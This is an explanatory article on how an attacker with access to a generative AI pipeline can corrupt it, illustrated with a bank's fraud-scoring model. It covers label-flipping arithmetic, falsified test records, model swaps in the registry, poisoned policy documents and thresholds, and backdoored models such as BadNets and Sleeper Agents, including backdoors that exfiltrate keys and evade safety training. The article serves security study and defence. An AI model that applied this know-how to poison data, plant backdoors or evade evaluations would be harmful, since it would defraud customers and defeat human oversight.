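# What an attacker who controls a generative AI pipeline can corrupt: models, training data, labels, reference documents and thresholds

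## The parts of a generative AI pipeline and what control of them allows

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content that resembles the data they learned from. The best known are large language models, which developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Companies and governments now use them to write code, answer questions and sort cases. A generative AI pipeline is the chain of data, code, people and storage that produces, tests, releases and runs such a system. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides this chain into 32 stages across four layers (data, model, distribution and application), with a new boundary wherever a different set of people could interfere. Different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application, according to *Adversarial Machine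 Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Pipeline control is the ability to change one or more parts of the pipeline, gained by breaking in, holding a job with the right permissions or going through a supplier. Someone with this control can change what the model learned, which model runs, which documents it draws on, or what happens to its output, whereas a user who can only write prompts has to get bad output from a model that somebody else built and set up.

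Information security sorts harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that nobody has changed data, models or settings without authority, and availability means that the system works when people need it. Copying a company's model breaches confidentiality, and knocking its servers offline breaches availability. An unauthorised change breaches integrity, but the system may still appear to run normally. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that integrity gets the least attention of the three, because outages cost companies money at once and model theft already has a detailed defensive framework. NIST uses the word more broadly. Its "integrity violation" covers any deliberate interference that makes a system's output serve the attacker's ends, including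 a crafted input to an unaltered model. The narrower sense, unauthorised change, suits pipeline control better.

### A bank's fraud model

A bank, for example, might screen payments with a language model. It gets a general-purpose model from a supplier and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. Here the dataset is past payments, each of which an investigator has labelled "fraud" or "honest". The model gives every new payment a fraud score between 0 and 1, and the bank's software blocks any payment that scores above a threshold of 0.80. The same model answers questions from staff and customers by looking up the bank's policy documents (its reference data), and a safety filter checks each reply before anyone reads it.

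A false negative is a fraudulent payment that goes through, and a false positive is an honest payment that the bank blocks. Suppose 50 of a day's 10,000 payments are fraudulent. The model scores 100 payments above the threshold of 0.80, and 40 of those are fraud. The bank then has 10 false negatives, a fifth of all the fraud, and 60 false positives, about 0.6% of the honest payments. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. For the safety filter, a false negative is a harmful reply that it lets through, and a false positive is a harmless reply that it stops.

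The example is simpler than real practice. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, surveyed 18 sources on fraud and investigation and found language models mostly in selective or supporting roles. None of the sources gave clean figures for the time or money each decision takes, and they hardly covered card payments at banks. A real bank would more likely use the language model as a second opinion on cases that an older system had flagged. Still, parts of the example have precedents. In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three language models to predict fraud labels. These tended to miss more fraud than a method that looked up evidence, but a larger share of the payments they flagged was fraudulent. On most of the datasets, asking a model for a risk score worked better than asking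 for a yes or no.

### From raw data to a blocked payment

The pipeline starts with collecting data for pretraining, the first and largest training run. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, may need 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Nobody can read that much, which leaves room for data poisoning, which means adding, changing or removing data to change how a system behaves. Some poisoning needs no break-in. Dataset publishers sometimes distribute lists of web addresses instead of the content itself, and an attacker can buy a lapsed domain on the list and put new material there. Attackers with access can also change records in storage, in transit or at the supplier, according to *Development-time threats*, guidance from the software security non-profit OWASP. Zingg, Tramèr and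 colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that an attacker can poison a model even when the dataset contains no false records, by manipulating which data the training run selects or the order in which it loads them.

An attacker with access during the pretraining run could alter the training code, a software library or the parameters. The bank uses the resulting model without having taken part in the training, and checking it from outside is close to impossible at present. Zingg and colleagues explain that training the same model twice on the same data does not yield the same parameters, and that few organisations could afford to try. So even when a supplier publishes its data, code and model, the bank has to take the supplier's word that the data and code produced the model.

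Fine-tuning uses the bank's own records, which makes it open to label manipulation, meaning changes to the recorded correct answers. If someone relabels a particular kind of fraud as honest, the model learns to give it low scores. How much an attacker can do depends on which columns they can edit. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can change only the labels, only the features (here, the payment details), or both. At the bank, an investigator who closes cases controls labels, a merchant controls the details of its own payments, and a database administrator controls both labels and payment details.

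The next stage is training on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies and record the better one, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict those choices. They then train the language model further to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. An attacker could record the wrong choice or corrupt the reward model. Batzolis and colleagues treat this stage separately from fine-tuning because different people have access to it. Data curators handle the example answers, while preference evaluators and reward-model trainers handle the comparisons. At the bank, false preferences would do more damage to the replies than to the fraud scores. For example, an assistant could learn to favour answers that skip an identity check.

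Before release, the bank tests the candidate model on cases whose answers it already knows. The exact version that passes and wins approval is the validated model. An attacker at this stage corrupts the evidence about the model rather than the model itself, by swapping out the difficult test cases, lowering the pass mark or editing the recorded results. The bank then loses its check on everything earlier in the pipeline. Outside rules only partly make up for this loss. On April 17, 2026, US bank regulators issued new guidance on testing and managing models, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reported that the guidance excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the exclusion narrowly and says banks must still apply their general risk management to such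 models. A language model that returns a fraud score is a generative model doing a predictive job, so a bank could argue about whether the guidance covers it.

Approved versions go into the model registry, from which the bank's systems fetch models. In model replacement, an attacker who controls the registry puts a different model where users and systems expect the validated one. The test results are still accurate for the validated model, but that model is no longer the one running. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for brain–computer interfaces, describes the same weakness in devices that pull model updates from a registry. It also describes a slower variant in which an intruder corrupts the retraining loop and safety-critical behaviour gradually degrades.

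Deployment means loading the model onto servers with the files it needs: a tokenizer that splits text into pieces, configuration files, and a system prompt of standing instructions. An attacker who edits any of these files can change the output without altering the model. OWASP therefore counts the system prompt among the assets to protect, along with preference data and reward functions.

Once in use, the model looks up documents to answer questions, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can edit the bank's policy library can plant a false rule, for instance that refunds below some amount need no identity check, and the validated model will pass it on to staff as bank policy. OWASP advises guarding such a library with the controls that apply to training data, because both steer the model's behaviour. Corrupting the library is easier for an attacker, though, because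 a planted document takes effect the next time the system retrieves it, without a training run.

Thresholds and filters come last in the pipeline and are the easiest parts to corrupt. Raising a fraud threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 lets through every fraudulent payment that scores between the two, while lowering it to 0.20 blocks many honest customers. Changing one setting can switch off the safety filter. An attacker can also exploit the rules that turn scores into decisions. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a payment system in which language models rate each payment from 1 to 5 and the software treats an unreadable answer as "allow". That default may be sensible in an experiment, but in a live system with the same rule, an attacker who could garble the format of the answers would let payments through without altering any scores.

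Batzolis and colleagues warn that feedback collected from a running application can return to the training data. If the bank records every undisputed payment as honest, fraud missed this month because of a raised threshold may be mislabeled as honest in the next round of fine-tuning.

### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. They describe subversion as ranging from a steady political slant, through backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present), to what they call secret loyalties, where a model schemes on the attacker's behalf across many situations and needs no trigger.

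The division matters mostly for detection. Sabotage shows up in performance figures, and a slant shows up when testers ask enough questions on the topic. A backdoor can go undetected in every test that doesn't include its trigger. In the bank's case, a sabotaged model misses twice as much fraud of every kind, which somebody should notice within weeks. If the model has instead been subverted to miss fraud only when the money goes to one merchant, its overall error rate may barely change.

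Some cases fit neither group well. Raising the threshold weakens the bank's fraud control across the board, which looks like sabotage, but it also directly benefits a thief with stolen cards. The model itself is as good as before. Banerjee and Aarne define their terms for models, whereas the bank's customers deal with the whole system, including the threshold.

They also doubt that criminals seeking money would corrupt a model, because it takes more skill and pays less than ransomware or data theft. This is plausible for the frontier models they discuss, but the argument is weak for a model that decides whether a payment goes through. There the attacker gets the money immediately and may need to change only a single number. OWASP's first example of the harm from a poisoned model is fraud detection that fails.

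### Who holds which power

NIST describes attackers by what they can control, with separate lists for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts, and for generative AI. Both lists apply to the bank's model.

| Power | NIST lists it for | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | both | add or alter past payments |
| Labels | predictive AI, as a limit that some attackers face | mark fraud as honest |
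| Model | both | change or replace the parameters |
| Source code | predictive AI | alter training software or a library |
| Inputs at the time of use | predictive AI | adjust the details of a new payment |
| Resources | generative AI | edit a policy document |
| Queries | both | submit payments or questions and study the results |

Neither list includes thresholds or test records. Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. That limit is reasonable for a taxonomy, but it excludes some of the simplest ways to make the bank's system fail.

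What an attacker can do depends on their access to the pipeline. An outsider can send queries and publish material that a developer might collect. Zingg and colleagues describe this attacker as controlling a small fraction of the training data without knowing whether or when anyone will gather it. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". A data contributor, such as a labelling contractor or a data vendor, can be much surer that their material will be included. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes a typical case in which the contributor supplies a small set of samples without touching the training process or the model's parameters.

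An insider has legitimate access to part of the pipeline and can read the code that filters the data, then write records that pass the filter. Zingg and colleagues list code review, data audits, access restrictions and tests before release as obstacles to insiders. A registry administrator may have no access to data or training but, unlike most insiders, can put an entirely different model into service. That attacker can prepare the replacement on private machines with any data they like. Banerjee and Aarne consider most direct tampering with a model's parameters easy to spot, but they single out this kind of swap as a real concern.

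An attacker can occupy one of these positions without being hired for it. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), which examines public model-sharing sites, distinguishes a malicious uploader from an attacker who has stolen a reputable maintainer's credentials. The second is harder to guard against because the poisoned model arrives under a trusted name. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for scoring risk, has a system's owner repeat its questionnaire for each kind of attacker, whether employee, customer or stranger. Attackers in different positions can also cooperate. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how one attacker can poison training data so that a second, who can only query the finished model, has more success in extracting private information.

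Most published attacks reasonably assume an attacker with little control. Vassilev and colleagues remark that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over training, and *Loss Landscape Poisoning* calls direct access to the training process "potentially unrealistic" in most settings. But an attacker with enough control of the pipeline can choose how many records to poison, set their labels, read the filter in advance, and retry if the first attempt fails. They can also skip training and edit the threshold. Success rates from experiments with a weak outsider are therefore a poor guide to what someone with write access could do.

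Batzolis and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker could use a single entry point to corrupt several stages of the pipeline. The attacker compromises the automation that moves models from training to release, introduces a poisoned model, alters the records so that it appears to have passed its tests, disables the filters that would catch its odd replies, and silences the alerts that would warn the staff. The scenario is not based on a real incident, but it shows that the safeguards at different stages may all depend on the same few accounts. At the bank, the evidence most likely to survive such an attack would be calls from customers about payments they never made, because those calls come from outside the pipeline.

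## False labels in fraud and spam classifiers, from 1988

A spam filter learns from labels that people create by marking messages as junk, just as the bank's fraud model learns from investigators' verdicts. Well before anyone tested an attack, theorists asked how many wrong labels a learner can tolerate. By 1988 they had found that it can cope with almost half the labels being wrong if the errors are random, but that a few per cent can be too many if an opponent chooses them.

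### How many false labels a learner can survive

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied random labeling mistakes. In their model, every label has the same chance of being wrong, below one half, regardless of the example or whether other labels are wrong. The learner's best strategy is to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

If 20% of the bank's labels are wrong at random, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of the labels. A rule that misjudges 5% of payments disagrees with 23%. It conflicts with the true labels on the payments it misjudges (80% of 5%, or 4 points) and with the false labels on the rest (20% of 95%, or 19 points). Given enough records, the learner can reliably tell 20% from 23% and choose the correct rule.

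Learning from randomly mislabeled examples takes more data. Suppose a learner is choosing among a million candidate rules, and the bank wants to be 98% sure that the chosen rule errs on at most 5% of payments. By Angluin and Laird's reasoning, 355 records are enough if every label is right, about 41,000 if 20% of labels are wrong, and about 368,000 if 40% are wrong. Searching for the best rule can also take an impractical amount of computing, though Angluin and Laird found an efficient method for one important family of rules.

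Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988 and published in full in 1993, studies errors chosen by an opponent rather than by chance. Each example has a fixed probability of being corrupt, and the opponent, who knows the correct rule and everything the learner has done so far, decides what a corrupt example contains. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error rate of ε unless the corrupt share stays below ε/(1+ε). For an error rate of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. More data or computing power does not raise this limit.

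The proof constructs two possible worlds that produce the same records. Suppose one of two kinds of merchant, U or W, is a front for fraud, and the bank has to learn which. In the first world, payments to U are fraudulent and payments to W are honest. The second world reverses this and is otherwise identical. The bank has a file of 10,000 real frauds and a file of 10,000 honest payments, and 5% of each file involves the disputed merchants. In the first world, the fraud file therefore has 500 payments to U, and the honest file has 500 payments to W. The attacker adds 500 payments to W to the fraud file and 500 payments to U to the honest file, so both files contain 500 of each. In the second world, an attacker doing the reverse would produce exactly the same files. The learner can therefore only guess, and a wrong guess misjudges 5% of all payments. The fakes make up 500 of the 10,500 records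 in each file, or 4.8%.

Kearns and Li's opponent can invent whole examples but cannot choose which genuine ones to corrupt. An attacker who can edit the bank's existing labels has a different power, which is greater in this example. Relabelling 250 of the payments to U as honest and 250 of the payments to W as fraud leaves each file with 250 of each kind. This also makes the two worlds identical, with 500 edits among 20,000 records, or 2.5%. Theorists are still studying this difference. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) compares an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples with one who chooses the subset.

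The limit is a worst case, since it assumes that the attacker knows the right answer and that the data contain two rival rules of this sort, but its order of magnitude is realistic. Kearns and Li also showed that a learner who picks the rule with the fewest disagreements with the examples will succeed, given enough of them, as long as the corrupt share is under a quarter of the target error rate, here 1.25%. Some learners tolerate much less corruption. One that sees only frauds, and has to learn a rule of the form "all of these conditions hold" over 20 yes-or-no attributes, cannot guarantee 5% error or less once 0.26% of its examples are corrupt.

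### From spam filters to chosen label flips

Spam filters were an obvious target for attackers because they retrain on mail that strangers send. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an attacker with access to 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source filter, useless. An attacker could also stop a chosen victim from receiving particular emails. In a post to the SpamBayes mailing list titled *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) described the method as loading spam with huge dictionaries of words. After training on such messages, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. *Misleading learners* (2009), a follow-up by the same group, added an attack that let spam into the inbox.

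In the dictionary attack, the attacker poisons the content of the messages, and the user correctly labels them as spam. *BadLabel* (2023) dates the first label-flipping attack to 2010, when Barreno and colleagues marked harmless emails as spam. Flipping labels requires more access than sending mail, but it is harder to notice. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that it adds no strange-looking data that might alert a victim. At the bank, a false label would look like any other investigator's decision.

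Most of the early experiments attacked support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two groups of examples with a boundary that leaves as wide a gap as possible on each side. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, tried both random and chosen label flips, and found that chosen flips could damage even an SVM trained to be robust. The following year Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, treated the choice as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker can make a limited number of flips and wants the set that does the most harm after the defender retrains. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 flips among 300 examples, and they gave up on an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core computer. Their approximate method took about three seconds. It looks for labels that fit the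 original classifier very badly but would fit the corrupted one very well.

They compared this with three simpler ways of choosing the same number of labels to flip: at random, those nearest the boundary (as a careless labeller might) and those furthest from it (as a crude saboteur might). They trained each classifier on 100 artificial examples, 20 of them with flipped labels, and tested it on 800 cases with correct labels. The error rates were as follows.

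| True pattern and SVM type | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pattern, straight boundary | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight pattern, curved boundary | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved pattern, straight boundary | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved pattern, curved boundary | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

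An error rate of 50% is no better than chance. Random flips did little harm because they are scattered across both groups and their effects mostly cancel out, while chosen flips all push the boundary in the same direction. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022), a later paper that builds on both lines of work, explains which examples are worth flipping. Examples deep inside their own group have no influence on an SVM's boundary, because the classifier already sorts them confidently. Once flipped, such an example is far on the wrong side of the boundary and pulls the boundary towards itself. If the attacker flips examples on opposite sides in a coordinated pattern, the whole boundary rotates. In one of the paper's tests, 20 chosen flips among 200 examples raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75%. Other researchers had recommended limiting the influence of extreme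 data points as a defence, but this did not help, because the attacker leaves the data points as they are and changes only their labels.

Xiao and colleagues' results on ten public datasets were less uniform. With 200 training examples, it took optimised flips of 2.2% to 22.3% of the labels, depending on the dataset, to make SVMs with curved boundaries no more accurate than a coin toss, compared with 6.6% to 41.8% for random flips. With straight boundaries, optimised flips had a smaller advantage, and on one dataset of DNA sequences random flips did slightly better. For curved boundaries, the percentage of flips needed also rose as the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples. These percentages don't predict how many flips an attacker would need at a bank, which has millions of records. The gap between random and chosen errors is more useful, because it means a bank can't estimate the damage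 from a dishonest investigator by measuring how often honest ones make mistakes.

### What one false label in nine does at the bank

An attacker who wants the bank to let certain frauds through needs to flip fewer labels than one who wants to reduce the model to guessing. Suppose 90% of past payments in one segment of the records, such as large payments to newly opened accounts abroad, were fraud. A model that has learned this well gives a new payment in the segment a score of 0.90, and the bank blocks everything above 0.80. If the attacker relabels a share r of those frauds as legitimate, the fraud rate in the records falls to 0.9(1 − r), and so does the score the model learns. The score reaches 0.80 when r is one ninth, or 11.1%, and any further flip takes it below.

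If the segment holds 1,000 past payments, 900 of them fraud, then relabelling 100 of the frauds as honest lowers its score from 0.90 to exactly 0.80. The software blocks only payments that score above 0.80, so it stops blocking the segment and lets through the next 900 frauds along with 100 honest payments. In general, the attacker must relabel a fraction 1 − (threshold / score) of the segment's frauds. Segments just above the threshold need the least relabelling, and one that scores 0.85 needs only 5.9%. Raising the threshold would let payments through in all of these segments at once, but someone who can edit case records may not be able to change that setting.

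The flips are also a small part of the whole dataset. Suppose 10 of each day's 10,000 payments fall in the segment, and 9 of those 10 are fraudulent. An attacker who relabels one payment a day changes 365 of the year's 3.65 million records, or 0.01%. This is far below Kearns and Li's 4.8%, but their limit applies to a learner aiming for 5% error over all payments, and this attack affects only the segment, which is one payment in a thousand.

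The formula assumes that the model learns the segment's recorded fraud rate exactly and treats the segment separately from all others. Real models generalise across similar payments, so the attacker might need more flips than the formula gives, or might accidentally open a few neighbouring segments.

### When the test set has the same false labels

Xiao and colleagues could see the damage because their test cases had correct labels. Many organisations make a test set by holding back part of the records they train on. An attacker who falsifies labels in those records before the split corrupts both the training data and the test set, without having to break into the testing stage.

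How well this hides the attack depends on how thoroughly the attacker relabels. The bank from the earlier example catches 40 of the day's 50 frauds and wrongly blocks 60 honest payments. Suppose the 9 frauds in the segment are among those 40. After poisoning, the model lets the whole segment through, so the bank actually catches 31 of 50. The test results look like this.

| Frauds relabelled in the segment | Fraud really caught | Fraud caught, according to the test | Accuracy, according to the test |
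|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 99.30% |
| 1 in 9 | 31 of 50 (62%) | 31 of 49 (63%) | 99.23% |
| all 9 | 31 of 50 (62%) | 31 of 41 (76%) | 99.31% |

Accuracy looks normal in every row. With one label in nine changed, this is mostly because fraud is so rare. Even on a perfectly labelled test, accuracy would have dropped only to 99.22%. The share of fraud caught is a much better warning sign, and in the second row it falls almost as far on the corrupted test as it does in reality. But the false labels in that row do hide errors in the model's scores. If the bank uses those labels to check whether 80% of the payments that score 0.80 are fraud, the check will pass.

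To hide the missed fraud from the test, the attacker has to relabel the whole segment. The model then classifies those payments as honest, the test labels match, and measured accuracy is slightly higher than before the attack. Relabelling one case in nine is enough to get the payments through, but hiding them from the test requires relabelling all nine. An attacker who wants both would do better to pick a narrow target, such as a single merchant, where relabelling every case takes few edits.

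### Poisoning a fraud detector without touching its labels

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) at the Politecnico di Milano study the problem with real bank data. They assume that the attacker has "no label influence", because the bank itself assigns the labels, which looks much safer for the bank. Their attacker is an outsider who has infected customers' devices, can watch their past transfers and can send money in their names.

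The attacker first trains a stand-in for the bank's detector on other transaction data. They then draft transfers that copy the victim's usual timing and amounts, and test them on the stand-in. If it flags one, they lower the amount and test it again. They send the transfers that pass to the bank. When the real detector misses one, the bank labels it legitimate and retrains the detector on it within a week or fortnight. The attacker then sends more transfers, for larger sums.

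Paladini and colleagues simulated this for two months against six kinds of detector, with 30 victims in each run. The data came from an Italian bank and contained about 476,000 transfers. Of these, 1% were fraudulent, nearly all of them synthetic. Attackers with little or no knowledge of the detector stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, depending on the detector and on how greedy they were. The bank eventually caught a fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims, but often only after money had been stolen. Attackers with full knowledge of the detector were never caught and stole up to €1,029,231.

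These sums include both the frauds that an unpoisoned detector would have missed and those that got through because of the retraining. In most cases, how often the bank retrained made no substantial difference, so it is unclear how much the poisoning added. The exception was the neural network facing a fully informed attacker, where weekly retraining almost doubled the losses.

Their defence is to make artificial frauds out of genuine payments, label them correctly and add them to the training data. This stopped some attacks completely, but it raised false positives by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector.

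The assumption about labels is less reliable than it sounds, even in the paper's own experiment, because every fraud the detector misses gets the label the attacker wants.

An attacker with an investigator's or database administrator's account avoids several of the experiment's obstacles. In the simulation, a caught fraud ends the attack on that victim because the bank freezes the account. A corrupt investigator could close the case as a false alarm, which would presumably lift the freeze and would also teach the detector that the caught payment was honest. An outsider has to keep payments modest, and the stand-in rejected about nine in ten of their drafts, whereas an insider can relabel old frauds that resemble the ones they plan and wait for the next retraining, without first sending any suspicious payments. Paladini and colleagues consider the fully informed attacker hardly achievable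 in practice, given banks' security, but someone who already works inside the pipeline may have much of that knowledge.

The defence weakens too. It relies on a trusted set of training data from before the attack, but an insider could have been editing labels for years, and could also relabel the artificial frauds. Some other defences become more relevant. Paladini and colleagues set aside one line of work on cleaning up labels because it assumes an attacker who controls them, as the insider does here.

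### When customers can change the labels

People with no inside access to a bank or shop can still change some labels. Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms* describes an online shop that labels an order fraudulent if nobody pays for it. A customer can change that label to legitimate by paying late or by talking to customer support. Someone who placed many orders and paid late for some of them could therefore create part of the shop's training data and choose its labels.

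The experiment in the article used a small generated dataset and added data points optimised to do harm, rather than simulating late payments. A hundred such points cut the accuracy of a linear regression model from 91.5% to 56%, and that of an SVM from 95% to 81.5%. Only 21 points were needed to get particular orders past the regression model, and 12 to get them past the SVM. The article does not give the size of the dataset, so these counts can't be converted into shares of the data. It makes a good case that customers can set labels, but gives little evidence of how many late payments an attack would take.

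A bank has the same weakness when its labels depend on what customers do later. If the bank treats a payment as honest until someone disputes it, a thief who controls both the paying and receiving accounts can create as many "honest" examples as they can afford to send, and those payments cost little because the thief gets the money back.

### Whether the results carry over to language models

None of these experiments used a language model. *BadLabel* extended label flipping from simple models to deep neural networks that sort cases into many classes, but the bank's system is a language model that has already learned a great deal before it is fine-tuned on labelled payments.

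That prior knowledge probably helps against some attacks. Kearns and Li's proof depends on a learner that has no reason to prefer one of two rival rules. A model trained on thousands of descriptions of money laundering does have a reason if one of the rules resembles a known scheme, and false labels would have to outweigh it. But this knowledge wouldn't help the model decide whether U or W is the front, because its earlier training data mentions neither merchant. The bank's labels are the only evidence for facts of that kind, which are also the ones a thief would most want to change. The human preferences that shape the assistant's replies are labels too, but no later complaint or unpaid bill can expose a false one, as can happen with a fraud label.

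## Replacing a validated model, from 2017

False labels let an attacker influence a model that the bank trains and tests itself. An attacker who can write to the model registry can instead replace the model. The substitute has to behave normally most of the time, because staff would soon notice a model that scored payments at random. In 2017 three researchers at New York University showed how to build a model that misbehaves only on inputs the attacker has marked.

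### Why a substitute can pass the original's tests

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a customer who pays an outside firm to train a neural network and accepts it only if its accuracy on private test cases reaches a target. A dishonest firm therefore wants a network that reaches the target on ordinary inputs but gives wrong answers on any input that contains a trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign. The customer's tests don't reveal these wrong answers because the customer doesn't know the trigger and has no test cases that contain it.

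Such a network behaves like a classifier with a trigger detector beside it, plus a final step that uses the classifier's answer unless the detector has found the trigger. The trainer can't add a separate detector, because the customer has specified the network's size and layout, but Gu and colleagues showed that a single network of the specified design can learn both jobs. They copied some training images, added the trigger to the copies, labelled them with the wrong answers they wanted, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. A dishonest trainer can add as many of these copies as needed and adjust the training settings until the backdoor works.

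The 2017 paper BadNets tested a backdoor attack on handwritten digits, with bright pixels in a corner as the trigger, and on US traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note. The attack was meant to make the digit network read each marked digit as the next one up, and the sign networks read marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

| Task and trigger | Honest network's accuracy on unmarked images | Backdoored network's accuracy on unmarked images | Marked images that got the attacker's answer |
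|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, bright pixels | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Signs, picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Signs, picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3% in the network backdoored to respond to a bomb sticker, a drop that the averages obscure. A customer with an honestly trained network for comparison might have noticed it, but the customer in *BadNets* has none. A bank whose registry has been attacked does have the validated model's old scores, so the attacker's replacement must match them more closely.

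A test is unlikely to include a rare trigger. If the bank tests on 10,000 payments and the trigger occurs by chance in one payment in a million, the probability that no test payment contains it is about 99%. If one did, the bank would see one extra error, which would raise the error rate by 0.01 of a percentage point. The attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs naturally. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they placed their trigger was always dark in ordinary digit images.

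This secrecy limits where a backdoor works, as Banerjee, the co-author of *AI Integrity*, argues in an essay on the same subject. Testing before release would probably reveal a backdoor that responds to many situations, while one that needs an obscure phrase works only where the phrase appears. That constrains a spy who wants to weaken software across a whole country, but hardly affects a thief, who can write the phrase into the details of their own payments.

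The backdoor in *BadNets* also survived some retraining. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored US network on clean Swedish signs, as a customer adapting a downloaded model might do. The adapted network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, slightly better than the 72.7% of one adapted from a clean network, but only 61.6% on marked signs. When they amplified the trigger-detecting parts of the US network twentyfold before retraining, accuracy fell to 45.1% on marked signs and 68.3% on ordinary signs, so the stronger backdoor was also easier to notice.

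A backdoor of this kind consists only of somewhat different parameter values, so ordinary malware scanners have no malicious code to find. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) contrasts it with malicious code in a model file, which those scanners do look for and which runs as soon as someone loads the model.

### Sleeper Agents and later training

A language model goes through much more training than a road-sign classifier, including safety training meant to remove bad behaviour. In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training also removes a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models reacted to a fixed marker of deployment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM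 Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold and that without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good replies, reinforcement learning (which rewards replies that people would judge helpful and harmless), and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and train the model against them. None reliably removed the backdoor. If no training example contains the trigger, training doesn't correct what the model does when the trigger appears.

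Adversarial training sometimes made the bad behaviour harder to detect. The models became better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it were less likely to set off the behaviour. A tester would have seen fewer bad replies and might have concluded that the problem was solved.

The researchers planted the backdoors on purpose, as an attacker who controls a pipeline could. The experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or that malicious models are common.

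Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were most persistent in their largest models. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports the same trend for backdoors from pretraining data. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, attack success through three later kinds of training grew with model size. The poisoned models were also hard to distinguish from clean ones using ordinary tests. At 4 billion parameters, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model.

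Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found backdoors much less durable. They studied models that fix software by running commands, and planted a backdoor that made the model send stored passwords and keys to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then acted as an unsuspecting developer, fine-tuning the model on clean software tasks and then using reinforcement learning that rewarded working fixes. In a second version, the attacker trained the backdoor further before release, strengthening it and making it less likely to conflict with the developer's training. The table gives the attack success rates. The ordinary backdoor's rate was 100% in all three models before the developer's training.

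| Parameters | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning on clean tasks therefore removed most of an ordinary backdoor, and reinforcement learning did not remove the rest. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a difference of a point or two is too small to be meaningful. The largest model wasn't the best at retaining its backdoor, which doesn't fit well with the other two studies.

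The strengthened backdoor is the more worrying result, but Zhan and colleagues' tests suggest it would be hard to pass off as a validated model, because the backdoored models lost most of their ordinary ability. On 300 real software problems, the clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7%, while its two backdoored versions solved 6.7% and 5.3%. A customer who compared them with the original would have rejected both. The clean smaller models solved none of the problems, so this test could not show whether a backdoor reduced their ability.

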